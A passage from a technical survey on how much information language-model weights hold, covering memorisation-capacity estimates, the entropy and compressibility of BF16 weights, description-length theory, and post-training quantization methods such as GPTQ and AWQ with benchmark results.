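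They also trained all the weights of a model with 2.2 million parameters, which makes a direct comparison with Morris and colleagues possible. The result depended on how long they trained:

| Trained parameters | 16,000 steps | 64,000 steps | 256,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights (2.2 million) | 3.04 | 3.62 | 3.95 |
| Rank-16 adapter on all layers (197,000) | 2.91 | 3.20 | 3.40 |
| Rank-5 adapter on MLP layers (38,000) | 2.61 | 2.89 | 3.06 |
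| Rank-8 adapter on attention layers (37,000) | 1.35 | 1.75 | 2.03 |

The full model's 3.95 bits per parameter is close to the FP32 mean of 3.83. This result from a separate group supports that estimate, although the group used the same method and started from a model already trained on Wikipedia text. The adapters stored less per parameter. An adapter on the MLP layers held 1.5 times as much as one of nearly the same size on the attention layers. On Qwen2.5, a family of ordinary pretrained language models, rank-1 adapters reached 2.0 to 2.5 bits per parameter and were still improving when training stopped.

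A low figure can reflect the scale of a network's outputs rather than how much an adapter can store. Tan and colleagues found that a rank-16 adapter stored only 0.71 bits per parameter on a network with random, untrained weights, against 2.80 on the model trained on Wikipedia text. The random network's outputs were on such a small scale that it could never give any token a probability above about 2%, so the adapter could save only about half of the 11 bits per token, however well it had memorised a sequence. When they added one trainable number that multiplied all the outputs, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter on the random network and 2.96 on the pretrained one, so it didn't need a pretrained network to store much.

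### The estimates side by side

Researchers measured the capacity of other trained networks before they measured that of large language models. *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo, 2017) reported about 5 bits per parameter for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time. *Memorization Capacity of Deep Neural Networks under Parameter Quantization* (Boo, Shin and Sung, 2019) studied the capacity of networks with quantized weights.

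| Source | What the network stores | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Cover; Gardner | Random yes/no answers, perceptron with unlimited precision | 2 (exact) |
| Krauth and Mézard | The same, with weights of +1 or −1 | 0.83 (calculated) |
| Collins and colleagues | Random data, recurrent networks | about 5 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts in biographies, 1,000 exposures | 2 to 2.3 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | The same, 100 exposures | about 1 |
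| Basareh and colleagues | Three-token facts | 2.04 to 2.19 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random sequences, BF16 | 3.51 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random sequences, FP32 | 3.83 |
| Tan and colleagues | Random sequences, all weights trained | 3.95 |
| Tan and colleagues | Random sequences, LoRA adapters on the small model | 2.0 to 3.4 |
| Song and Ye | One random label per example | 0.785 |

Only the perceptron figures are for the best possible weights. The others depend on an optimiser, which may miss better solutions, so they are lower bounds on capacity. A high figure is therefore more informative than a low one. If one group reaches 3.9 bits and another gets 0.8 from a similar architecture, the lower figure mostly reflects the conditions of training.

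Training time has a large effect. Allen-Zhu and Li's figure doubled between 100 and 1,000 exposures, and Tan and colleagues' full model gained 30% between 16,000 and 256,000 steps. The gains shrink as training continues, and over the last doubling the full model and the better adapters improved by only 2 to 4%.

The estimates also depend on which parameters are counted. Tan and colleagues count only the parameters they trained, although the adapter can't work without the frozen model underneath. Their rank-16 adapter stored about 670,000 bits, which is 3.4 bits per trained parameter but less than 0.3 bits per parameter across all 2.4 million in the combined network. Allen-Zhu and Li's figure is similarly higher because they leave out the unused rows of the embedding table.

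None of this explains why models store 2 bits of facts per parameter but about 3.6 bits of random sequences. Training time is an unlikely cause, because Basareh and colleagues' training runs were much longer. The embedding table is also unlikely to be the cause, because Morris and colleagues' models used every row of theirs, and the parameters in the added rows held as much as the others. Rounding is not the cause either, because Allen-Zhu and Li measured the 2-bit figure on 16-bit models, although Morris and colleagues describe it as an estimate made by quantization.

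The remaining possibility is the data, and part of the difference may be information that the biography formula doesn't count. When each person had one fixed biography, the model could also memorise its wording. With 11 trillion possible wordings, that would add as much as 43 bits per person to the 55 bits for names and attributes in a set of a million people. A model that stored both would score nearly 2 bits per parameter on the facts while holding about 3.5 in total. This can't be the whole explanation, because in the main experiment the wording kept changing and the model still stored only about 2 bits of facts per parameter.

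Linking a name to several separate values may be harder for gradient descent than learning a string in which each token follows from those before it. None of these groups tested this directly by training the same model, with the same settings, on both kinds of data. For now, 2 bits per parameter is the better estimate of how many facts a model can hold, and 3.5 to 4 is the better estimate of how much arbitrary text its weights could reproduce. Both figures apply to data repeated far more often in training than most web text is.

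### From random tokens to real text

Memorisation is harder to measure in real text because a model can predict a sentence fairly well without having seen it, so a short code length doesn't prove that the model has stored that sentence. Morris and colleagues therefore compare the model with a reference model trained on much more text. The reference represents general knowledge of the language, and only the bits that the smaller model saves beyond it count as memorised.

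Morris and colleagues also trained models on 64-token pieces of web text after removing duplicates. As the dataset grew, the memorised total rose until it approached the model's capacity, then fell as the model relied more on general patterns. The loss on new text got worse as the dataset's size approached the capacity and began to improve once it exceeded it. They had calculated that capacity from the random-token experiments, so these results suggest that the figure is also relevant to models trained on text, at least small ones.

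The estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter doesn't imply that a large language model holds that much specific text. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could store about 29 billion bits. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so it would have about 0.002 bits of capacity per token. Such a model has to rely almost entirely on patterns that many texts share, which the memorised total excludes by design. None of these studies measured how many bits per parameter these patterns take up.

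Models memorise their training text very unevenly. In a 20-million-parameter model trained on more text than it could hold, the passages memorised most were mainly the few that contained Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew. The model could reproduce one Japanese passage in full from its first token alone.

Training on a useful task may also leave most of the capacity empty. Tan and colleagues trained an adapter with 2.2 million parameters on 2,000 three-digit additions and their answers. At 2 bits per parameter, it could have held over 4 million bits. It stored about 193 bits specific to those sums, after subtracting the score of adapters trained on other sums. The base model could already do most of the additions, so there was little to memorise. When Tan and colleagues hid random two-digit codes among the examples of another task, the adapter stored 92% of the bits in those codes.

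Larger models are out of reach for this kind of experiment, because few people outside the companies that build them know exactly what data the models were trained on. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* instead tests them with obscure factual questions, such as the year in which a little-known museum opened. After removing ambiguous questions, the paper used the remaining 1,311 to test 93 models with published sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size, and size accounted for 91% of the variance in accuracy.

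Newer models were not significantly more accurate at recalling facts than older models of the same size. Accuracy at a given size rose by 0.13 percentage points per month of release date, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33. If fact storage per parameter had improved as quickly as general benchmark performance per parameter, accuracy would have risen by 1.29 points a month. In mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted accuracy better than the number active on each token, as expected from Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments.

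These results fit the idea that a parameter holds a roughly constant amount of factual knowledge, whatever the model's age or maker, but they give almost no information about what that amount is. The study fits a line to accuracy against size and uses it to estimate unknown sizes, so the calculation doesn't use the 2 to 4 bits quoted from earlier work. The line would look the same if every model held half a bit per parameter. Calculating the number of bits would require knowing how many facts a model has stored in total, which can't be determined from a quiz of 1,311 questions.

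Some of the relationship with size also comes from how the author chose the questions. He tested candidate questions on six models of increasing size and discarded the ones that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong, which were about 15% of the total. These questions may well be ambiguous, as he argues, but removing them favours a pattern in which larger models know more. He also excluded from the calibration some models that refused too many questions or seemed damaged by later training. Five of the six models he used to sort the questions are also in the calibration set, but predicting each model's size from the others gave almost the same fit.

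The predictions for individual models are rough, with a 90% interval from about a third of the estimate to three times the estimate. The method estimates about 490 billion parameters for Nemotron-70B, which has 70 billion, and about 18 billion for Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion. Refusals lower the estimates because they count as wrong answers. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus falls from 892 billion parameters for version 4.5 to 236 billion for version 4.8, which the author attributes to the later model declining to answer more often. He estimates 5.3 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 Pro, but the largest model of known size in his data has 1.6 trillion.

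## What the remaining stored bits contain

A BF16 weight takes up 16 bits, and the capacity experiments account for only two to four of them. Roughly another five are redundancy in the number format, which a compression program can remove without changing any weight. The remaining seven to nine bits can't be removed this way, but they don't show up as knowledge of the training data either. Some are left over from the network's random starting values, and many may be digits too fine to affect its predictions.

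### How far lossless compression gets

Zhang and colleagues could store weights losslessly in about 11 bits because the exponent has an entropy of only about 2.6 bits. In *ZIPSERV*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar exponent entropy of 2.57 to 2.74 bits in three language models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, which puts the limit of lossless compression at about 10.6 bits per weight. In *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) put the limit at 11 to 12 bits for models of 1.5 to 405 billion parameters.

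Exponents are predictable because most weights are similar in size. One exponent value covers a doubling in magnitude, such as 0.0078 to 0.0156, so seven consecutive values cover a 128-fold range. Fan and colleagues found that seven consecutive exponents cover 97.1% of the weights on average in 3,875 weight matrices from four model families. For random numbers from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), the figure would be 97 to 98%.

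Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LCT*, calculated the entropy of Gaussian numbers rounded to BF16. The exponent has 2.55 bits of entropy, and the sign and mantissa together have 7.92 once the exponent is known, for a total of 10.46. The width of the Gaussian makes little difference, because multiplying every number by a constant mostly shifts the exponents. In the trained language model Nemotron-H-8B, the exponents of the six largest groups of weights had 2.58 to 2.70 bits. By this measure, trained weights look much like random Gaussian numbers. They are slightly harder to compress, because very large and very small values are more common than in a Gaussian.

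### Why high entropy is not knowledge

These entropies are calculated from a histogram, a count of how often each value occurs. Shuffling the values within every weight matrix would leave the histograms unchanged and the entropy at about 10.6 bits, but the network would produce nonsense. The knowledge stored in a model depends on the position of each value, which the histogram does not record.

Training also seems to have little effect on the figure. When Zhu, Sun and their co-authors trained a GPT-style model with 162 million parameters, its compressed weights took up 11.125 bits each after both 2 and 3,350 training steps. Their setting reserves a fixed 3.125 bits for each exponent, so a small change in entropy would not have been visible. But the model learned nearly everything it knew between those two points, and the compressed size did not grow by two to four bits per weight.

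Some papers on lossless compression give much lower limits than 10.6 bits. *To Compress or Not?* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives a limit of 4.67 bits per weight from a theory of how random noise in training shapes the weights. This limit is the sum of a maximum exponent entropy of 2.67 bits, one sign bit and one mantissa bit. The single mantissa bit is an assumption. A BF16 weight has seven, all nearly incompressible, and a lossless format has to keep them. The formula for the maximum exponent entropy also fails for some of the distributions it is meant to cover. For a tail exponent of 1, it gives at most 2 bits, but the distribution in the theorem has an entropy of 2.9 bits.

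Tan, Chen and their co-authors report that lossless compression could shrink models by up to ten times, but the largest savings are for weights already rounded to 4 bits. Most of these weights fall on a few of the 16 available values, so their entropy is low. The rounding discarded information that lossless compression can't restore. For the original BF16 weights, the saving is 4 to 5 bits out of 16.

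### Signs left over from initialisation

A weight's sign is a simple example of a stored bit that is unpredictable but mostly doesn't come from the data. *Sign Lock-In* (Sakai and Ichikawa, 2026) separated the weight matrices of three trained networks into signs and magnitudes. The networks were two image classifiers (ResNet18 and MLP-Mixer) and a small language model (TinyLlama). The magnitudes were fairly easy to approximate with simpler matrices, but the signs were not. By several statistical tests, the signs were almost indistinguishable from coin flips, with an entropy close to the maximum of 1 bit each.

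The signs of the trained weights look random mainly because they were random before training, rather than because training stored information in them. Sakai and Ichikawa trained a transformer language model from scratch and tracked how many weights had a different sign from the one they started with. The share rose early in training but typically stayed well below half, which is about what it would have been if training had made the final signs independent of the initial ones.

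The explanation is that a weight can change sign only by passing through zero. Each training step is small, so a weight of ordinary size needs many steps in the same direction to get there, and most never do. Sakai and Ichikawa prove that repeated flips become exponentially rarer. If $h$ bounds the chance that a weight ever comes close to zero, and $g$ the chance that it comes back after moving away again, then

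$$\Pr(\text{at least } k \text{ flips}) \le h\,g^{\,k-1},$$

plus a small term for unusually large steps. If $h$ and $g$ were both 0.1, for example, at most one weight in a hundred would flip twice. They estimated both quantities for networks of about 30 million to over 10 billion weights, and both fell as the networks grew.

The share of signs that flip during training limits how much information the signs can hold about the training data. If one sign in ten had flipped, someone who knew the initial signs could encode the final ones in an average of 0.47 bits each, so at most 0.47 bits per sign could reflect the data. If one in five had flipped, the limit would be 0.72 bits. The actual amount would be lower because some flips are due to chance.

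The trained model still needs its initial signs, because training adjusts all the other weights to fit them. Reversing them afterwards would stop the network from working. A stored bit can therefore be essential to a network's function and still hold no information about the data. Sakai and Ichikawa suggest generating the signs from a compact formula before training, and training in a way that discourages flips. A program could then regenerate the signs instead of storing them.

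The low-order digits of a trained weight probably also depend heavily on its random initial value, because the weight is that value plus the sum of its updates. But Sakai and Ichikawa's evidence covers only signs.

### Counting only the digits that matter

Low-order digits could in theory identify the training data without being useful to the network. Suppose training is deterministic, with fixed initial weights and a fixed order of examples. Changing a single example would then alter the last digits of many weights. The finished weights might differ for every possible dataset, and so have high mutual information with the data. The capacity experiments avoid this problem by counting only information that improves the model's predictions.

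Another solution is to define the information in a weight by how much error it tolerates. If any value between 0.01 and 0.02 gives nearly the same loss, the weight doesn't need to be recorded more precisely than that. Hinton and van Camp turned this idea into a training method in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993). They added Gaussian noise to each weight and adjusted the amount during training. More noise reduces the information in the weight but increases the network's expected error, so training balances the two. They argued that a network generalises well when its weights contain much less information than the correct answers in its training data.

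The amount of information in a noisy weight corresponds to the length of a real message, because of a technique called bits-back coding. The sender transmits an exact value picked at random from the tolerated range. This takes many digits, but any value in the range would do, so the sender can let another message determine the choice. The receiver recovers that message, so its bits don't count as information in the weight. The remaining bits specify the range. *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding* (Honkela and Valpola, 2004) traces the technique to Wallace in 1990 and to Hinton and van Camp, and uses it to connect this kind of training with Bayesian statistics.

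In 1997 Hochreiter and Schmidhuber applied the same idea to the shape of the loss around a trained network. In a flat minimum, the weights can move some distance in many directions without noticeably raising the loss, so they can be stored with fewer digits than in a sharp minimum. They developed a training method to find flat minima, on the principle that a network with a shorter description should generalise better.

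Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019), in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, put these ideas into a general definition. Before seeing the data, one chooses a broad distribution $p_0$ of plausible weights. After training, one describes the weights by a narrower distribution $q$, which represents the tolerated noise, and chooses it to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim q}\,[L(w)] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_0).$$

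The first term is the expected loss with noisy weights. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures the information needed to narrow $p_0$ down to $q$. Its value at the minimum is the information in the weights. $\beta$ sets how much extra loss is accepted to save one bit. A larger $\beta$ favours more noise and a shorter description, so the amount of information in the weights depends on $\beta$ and has no single value.

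When both distributions are Gaussian, the result has a simple form. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of $p_0$ and $h$ the curvature of the loss as one weight changes, ignoring interactions with other weights. The best noise variance for that weight is

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{\beta/2}{h + \beta/(2s^2)}.$$

If the loss is flat in that direction, $h$ is zero and $\sigma$ equals $s$, so the noise is as wide as the initial distribution and there is no need to specify the weight's value. At high curvature, each fourfold increase in $h$ halves the tolerated noise and adds one bit to the description.

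Mutual information is a special case of this definition. If the probability of each possible dataset is known and $p_0$ is chosen to minimize the average value across datasets, that average is the mutual information between the weights and the data. Otherwise, the two can differ greatly. In a toy model with one parameter, Achille and colleagues found that the curvature-based estimate was orders of magnitude higher than the mutual information. The persistent signs suggest one reason for such gaps, since a digit can affect the loss without depending on the data.

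### What a given tolerance costs

The cost of recording a weight to a given precision is easy to calculate if the weights are Gaussian with standard deviation $s$. Suppose rounding moves each weight to the nearest multiple of a step $d$. The probability of landing on a particular multiple is roughly the height of the bell curve there times $d$, so the entropy of the rounded weight is about

$$H \approx \tfrac12\log_2(2\pi e\,s^2) - \log_2 d = \log_2\frac{4.13\,s}{d}.$$

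| Rounding step | Bits per weight |
|---|---|
| $s$ | 2.05 |
| $s/2$ | 3.05 |
| $s/4$ | 4.05 |
| about $s/340$ (typical gap in BF16) | 10.46 |

Halving the step adds one bit. The formula is approximate but works well even for coarse steps. At $d = s$ it gives 2.05 bits, while the exact figure is 2.10. For a layer whose weights have a standard deviation of 0.02, a step of 0.01 requires 3.05 bits. Specifying a weight to within Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about a quarter of $s$ takes as many bits as rounding it to a step of $s$.

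The last row of the table uses the geometric average of the gaps between BF16 numbers for Gaussian weights, because the gaps vary with the size of the weight. This reproduces the 10.46 bits calculated in *LCT*. About 8.4 of those bits describe detail finer than one standard deviation. If a network could tolerate errors of that size in all its weights at once, those bits would not affect its predictions.

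These figures of 2.05 and 3.05 bits don't explain the measured capacities, although they are close to the 2 bits per parameter found for facts and the 3.5 to 4 found for random sequences. The steps in the table are arbitrary, and a step of $0.34s$ would give 3.6 bits. The formula also doesn't involve the training data, so an untrained network with Gaussian weights would give the same result. The similarity suggests that weights recorded to within a half or a third of a standard deviation would have enough room for everything the capacity experiments found, but not that trained networks store it in those leading digits.

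### Flatness depends on scale

There is a well-known objection to measuring information by flatness. Take a network in which one weight $w_1$ multiplies an input, a ReLU function replaces negative results with zero, and a second weight $w_2$ multiplies what is left:

$$y = w_2\max(0,\,w_1x).$$

Multiplying $w_1$ by 100 and dividing $w_2$ by 100 leaves every output unchanged. The network then tolerates errors 100 times as large in $w_1$ but only one-hundredth as large in $w_2$. Repeating this across a network can make the same function look as sharp or as flat as one likes. Achille and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Dinh and colleagues with examples of sharp minima that still generalise well.

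The objection is decisive against measuring flatness as an absolute distance, but it is weaker against counting bits. Scaling a whole layer by 100 multiplies both the spread of its weights, $s$, and the tolerated step, $d$, by 100, so the bit count $\log_2(4.13\,s/d)$ stays the same. Integer formats allow for this scaling by giving each group of weights its own scale factor.

This reply works only when all the weights that share a scale grow or shrink together. If someone scaled up only a few neurons in a layer, the spread of the whole group would increase while the other neurons still needed the original step, so the number of bits would rise even though the function hadn't changed. The number of bits therefore depends partly on the choice of code. Achille and colleagues accept this and compare choosing a code to choosing a unit of measurement.

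A more general reply comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different parameter settings give the same function. Instead of the distance the weights can move, it considers the volume $V(\varepsilon)$ of all nearby settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the trained network's. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the volume shrinks roughly as

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda},$$

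leaving out a logarithmic factor. The exponent $\lambda$ is called the local learning coefficient. Rescaling the weights changes $c$ at most, and leaves $\lambda$ alone.

If the loss rises quadratically from its minimum in all $P$ directions, then $\lambda = P/2$. Flat directions make $\lambda$ smaller. For instance, if a model has two weights and its loss is $w_1^2$, then $w_2$ doesn't affect the loss, so $\lambda$ is 1/2 instead of 1, and $w_2$ needs no digits.

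Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, use this to extend the older theory of description length to neural networks. They also give an informal argument about quantization. If rounding divides the space of weights into small cells, a cell should be no larger in volume than the region of acceptable settings. The number of bits needed per weight is then about

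$$b \approx \frac{\lambda}{P}\log_2\frac{1}{\varepsilon}.$$

Making the permitted rise in loss four times smaller requires one more bit per weight if $\lambda = P/2$, but only a quarter of a bit if $\lambda = P/8$. The formula leaves out $c$, which could add or remove several bits per weight in a large network, so it predicts only how the number of bits changes with the permitted rise. Comparing volumes is also approximate, because a cell with a small enough volume can still extend outside a long, thin region.

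They tested the idea on Pythia, a family of open language models with published copies from many points in training. For models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, they estimated $\lambda$ by moving the weights randomly near their trained values and measuring the average rise in loss. They then rounded each model's weights to evenly spaced values and looked for the smallest number of values that kept the loss within 0.5 of the original. This is a generous limit. In natural logarithms, a rise of 0.5 lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct token by about 39%. Copies with a higher estimated $\lambda$ needed more values, and linear fits to this relationship had an $R^2$ of 0.98.

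That correlation is weaker support for the theory than it sounds. Urdshals and colleagues left some of the saved copies out of the fits. They also fitted straight lines between $\lambda$ and the number of rounded values, whereas the formula predicts a straight line between $\lambda$ and the number of bits, which is the logarithm of that number. And because $\lambda$ and the number of values both increased during training, anything else that grew steadily would have shown a similar correlation. The experiment shows more directly that, over much of training, the Pythia models needed increasingly fine rounding to stay within the same loss limit, so digits that made little difference early on came to matter later.

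## Rounding a trained model to 8, 4 and fewer bits

Urdshals and colleagues rounded the Pythia models to test a theory, but most people round a trained model to make it fit into less memory. The usual method, post-training quantization, needs no further training and takes minutes to hours. With current methods, a language model loses almost no performance at 8 bits per weight, and at 4 bits it often loses about a percentage point on standard tests. Performance falls steeply somewhere below 4 bits, at a point that differs between models by more than a bit per weight.

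### From weights to codes

In the integer formats, typically 128 neighbouring weights in one row of a weight matrix share a scale. A quantization program chooses the scale, divides each weight in the group by it, rounds the results to whole numbers called codes, and stores the codes with the scale.

A group of four weights, 0.11, −0.42, 0.07 and 0.70, can be stored in 4 bits each with one shared scale. The largest signed 4-bit code is 7, so a scale of 0.70/7 = 0.1 maps the largest weight to that code. Dividing each weight by the scale and rounding gives the codes 1, −4, 1 and 7, and multiplying the codes by the scale gives the recovered weights 0.1, −0.4, 0.1 and 0.7. Rounding changes each weight by at most half the scale, or 0.05.

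If the 0.70 were 7.0 instead, the step would be 1.0 and the other three weights would all round to zero. The main reason for using small groups is to limit this effect, because an unusually large weight, or outlier, then affects the rounding of only the few weights in its own group.

Small groups take more storage, because each needs its own scale. A 16-bit scale shared by four weights adds 4 bits to each, so the example actually uses 8 bits per weight. Shared by 128 weights, it adds only 0.125. Many formats also store a zero point, a whole number that shifts the range so that it needn't be centred on zero. For codes of $b$ bits in groups of $G$ weights, the true cost per weight is then

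$$b + \frac{16 + b}{G}.$$

With groups of 128 weights, a "4-bit" format takes 4.156 bits per weight, a "3-bit" format takes 3.148 and a "2-bit" format takes 2.141. With groups of 32, a "2-bit" format takes 2.56.

These figures still leave out the unrounded parts of the model, often the embedding table and the output layer. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (2026), which pools published results on quantized models, reports that 4-bit rounding shrinks a model with 14 billion parameters from about 28 gigabytes to about 10. That averages 5.7 bits per parameter across the whole model.

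Another way to deal with outliers is clipping, which sets the scale for a slightly narrower range and replaces any weight outside it with the nearest allowed value. A program can also keep a few outliers in 16 bits and store their positions, or rotate the weight matrix before rounding so that no single weight stands out. The spacing of the allowed values matters less when each scale covers a small group of weights. In tests on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, *A Comprehensive Evaluation on Quantization Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) found that 4-bit floating point, whose values lie closer together near zero, clearly beat 4-bit integers when a whole channel shared one scale, but the two hardly differed with smaller groups.

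### How large the errors are

If a weight is equally likely to lie anywhere between two allowed values, its rounding error is spread evenly from $-d/2$ to $d/2$, where $d$ is the step. The average error is zero and the variance is

$$\frac{1}{d}\int_{-d/2}^{d/2} e^2\,de = \frac{d^2}{12}.$$

The typical error is the square root of this, about $0.29d$, or 0.029 for a step of 0.1. Each extra bit doubles the number of allowed values, so it roughly halves both the step and the typical error.

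For weights from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation $s$, the smallest and largest in a group of 128 lie about $5.2s$ apart on average. Dividing that range into equal steps gives the following errors:

| Bits | Allowed values | Step | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 0.020$s$ | 0.006$s$ |
| 4 | 16 | 0.35$s$ | 0.10$s$ |
| 3 | 8 | 0.74$s$ | 0.21$s$ |
| 2 | 4 | 1.7$s$ | 0.50$s$ |

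At 8 bits the rounding errors are less than 1% of the typical weight. At 4 bits they are about 10%, and at 2 bits about 50%.

The effect on the loss depends on its curvature. Near a minimum, the loss rises with the square of the distance moved. If the errors are small and independent, the expected rise is

$$\Delta L \approx \frac{d^2}{24}\sum_i h_i,$$

where $h_i$ is the curvature of the loss as weight $i$ changes. Removing one bit doubles $d$, so it should make the rise in loss about four times larger. A model with twice the total curvature should lose twice as much from the same rounding.

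### Whether the errors average out

Each output of a layer sums thousands of weighted inputs, so the rounding errors in the weights partly cancel, but their sum still tends to grow with the number of inputs. If weight $i$ has an error $\delta_i$, the output changes by $\sum_i \delta_i x_i$. For independent errors and a rounding step $d$, the variance of this change is $\frac{d^2}{12}\sum_i x_i^2$. The success of quantization is therefore only partly explained by errors averaging out, though people often explain it that way.

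Rounding errors shrink relative to a layer's output only when the products of weights and inputs tend to have the same sign. Suppose a layer has 4,096 inputs of size 1, weights of size $s$ and rounding errors of $0.1s$. The summed error is typically $0.1s \times \sqrt{4096} = 6.4s$. If the signs of the weights are unrelated to the signs of the inputs, the output is typically $64s$, so the error is 10% of it, the same as for a single weight. If every product has the same sign, the output is $4096s$ and the error is only 0.16%. Even a correlation of 0.1 between weights and inputs gives an output of about $410s$ and an error of about 1.6%.

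An untrained network should lack such coherence, so it is a useful comparison. In *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026) rounded the weights of Qwen3-32B, a 64-layer language model, and those of a copy with random weights to a 4-bit floating-point format. Judging by the similarity they report, rounding changed the weights by almost the same relative amount in both, about 9.5%. Yet by the last layer, the error in the random network's internal values was 5.5 times larger than in the trained model's in absolute terms, and 6.7 times larger relative to the values themselves. So small weight errors can't fully explain why the trained model still works after rounding.

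Chen and colleagues traced much of the difference to the way errors in successive layers combine. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a vector called the hidden state, so the error after a layer is the error from earlier layers plus any new error. The new errors were almost unrelated to the earlier ones in the random network, but tended to point in the opposite direction in the trained network. Over the first 48 layers, this cancelled half of the squared error that the layers would otherwise have added.

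They also tested this by changing the new errors in layers 17 to 48. Removing the part of each new error that opposed the inherited error, while keeping the new error the same size, raised the relative error at the end by a factor of 2.9. Reversing the new errors wherever they opposed the inherited ones raised it by a factor of 8.4. The later layers of a trained network therefore partly correct the errors of earlier ones, in addition to the errors averaging out.

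The rounded model's most likely next token still differed from the original's at 8 to 13% of positions, depending on the text, but its average accuracy on six benchmarks was only 0.43 percentage points lower. Chen and colleagues argue that the output layer especially protects the scores of the highest-ranked tokens. Many of the changed positions probably had several plausible continuations, and to answer a multiple-choice question correctly, the model only has to score the right answer above a few others.

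### Compensating for errors with GPTQ

Rounding each weight to its nearest allowed value ignores the other weights in the sum. GPTQ, a method that Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022) introduced and that remains one of the most widely used, takes them into account. For a weight matrix $W$ and a sample of the layer's inputs $X$, it looks for rounded weights $\hat W$ that minimise

$$\lVert WX - \hat WX\rVert^2,$$

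the squared change in the layer's output on the sample. It works as follows:

1. Run some text through the model and record the inputs to the layer. Frantar and colleagues used 128 passages of 2,048 tokens from the web. From these, compute the matrix $H = 2XX^\top$, which measures how strongly each pair of inputs varies together.
2. Round one weight $w_q$ in a row to its nearest allowed value, $\hat w_q$.
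3. Adjust all the weights in the row that are not yet rounded, to make up for the error as well as possible. The best adjustment is
$$\delta = -\frac{w_q - \hat w_q}{[H^{-1}]_{qq}}\,(H^{-1})_{:,q}.$$
4. Round the next weight, starting from its adjusted value, and continue to the end of the row.
5. Once a block of layers is finished, run the sample text through the rounded block and use the result as input for the next one. Later blocks can then adapt to the errors of earlier ones.

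Suppose a row has two weights, 0.14 and 0.24, with a step of 0.1. Their inputs have the same variance and a correlation of 0.9. Nearest rounding gives 0.1 and 0.2, so both weights are 0.04 too low. Because the inputs usually rise and fall together, the two errors add up to a typical output error of 0.078.

GPTQ also rounds 0.14 down to 0.1, but then adds 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036 to the other weight, which becomes 0.276 and rounds to 0.3. Now one weight is 0.04 too low and the other 0.06 too high. The sum of the squared weight errors rises from 0.0032 to 0.0052, but the typical output error falls to 0.030.

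GPTQ therefore preserves the layer's output, even when that means not rounding a weight to its nearest value. It stores 0.24 as the code for 0.3, so the code can't be read as the leading digits of the original weight. If the inputs were uncorrelated, there would be nothing to adjust, and GPTQ would give the same result as nearest rounding.

An older version of the method chose the rounding order separately for each row, at each step picking the weight whose rounding would add the least error. Frantar and colleagues found that one fixed order for all rows worked nearly as well. The rows could then share the same calculations, so one graphics processor could quantize a model with 175 billion parameters in about four hours.

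The main measure was perplexity, the exponential of the model's average loss per token. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 8 equally likely tokens. For OPT-175B, a language model from 2022, perplexity on Wikipedia text was 8.34 at 16 bits. With one scale per row, nearest rounding raised it to 10.54 at 4 bits and to about 7,300 at 3 bits, while GPTQ raised it to only 8.37 at 4 bits and 8.68 at 3 bits. Three bits per weight were therefore enough to hold nearly everything the model needed, but rounding to the nearest value didn't produce the right codes.

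Activation-aware weight quantization (AWQ) protects the weights with the largest inputs, since errors in those weights affect the output most. In the earlier group of four, suppose the third weight, 0.07, has a very large input. AWQ could multiply the weight by 4 and divide its input by 4, which leaves their product unchanged. The weight 0.70 still sets the step at 0.1, so 0.28 rounds to 0.3. Because the input is divided by 4, the rounded weight acts like 0.075 on the original input, an error of 0.005 instead of 0.03.

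*BitShare* (Ren, Paria and colleagues, 2026) cites the observation behind the method. The method's developers found that rounding a model with 6.7 billion parameters to 3 bits raised its perplexity from 10.86 to 23.54. When they kept the 1% of channels with the largest inputs at 16 bits, perplexity rose only to 11.39.

Other methods replace evenly spaced values with a codebook, a table of allowed combinations of several weights. A 16-bit code can select any of 65,536 entries, so if each entry holds eight weights, the code uses 2 bits per weight. These methods reach lower perplexity at 2 bits than evenly spaced values do, but the software has to look up or decode every combination, and the methods often need some retraining.

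### Benchmarks at 8 and 4 bits

The largest evaluation is *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (Kurtić, Marques and colleagues, 2024), which ran more than 500,000 tests on Llama 3.1 models of three sizes. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) still calls it the most comprehensive study of its kind. The table gives average scores on two collections of benchmarks. The harder one includes graduate-level science and competition mathematics, and its scores are rescaled so that guessing earns zero.

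| Llama 3.1 model | Easier tests: 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | Harder tests: 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 74.1 | 73.6 | 73.1 | 27.6 | 27.9 | 26.5 |
| 70 billion | 84.4 | 84.2 | 84.0 | 41.7 | 41.7 | 40.6 |
| 405 billion | 86.8 | 86.9 | 86.8 | 48.7 | 48.7 | 48.2 |

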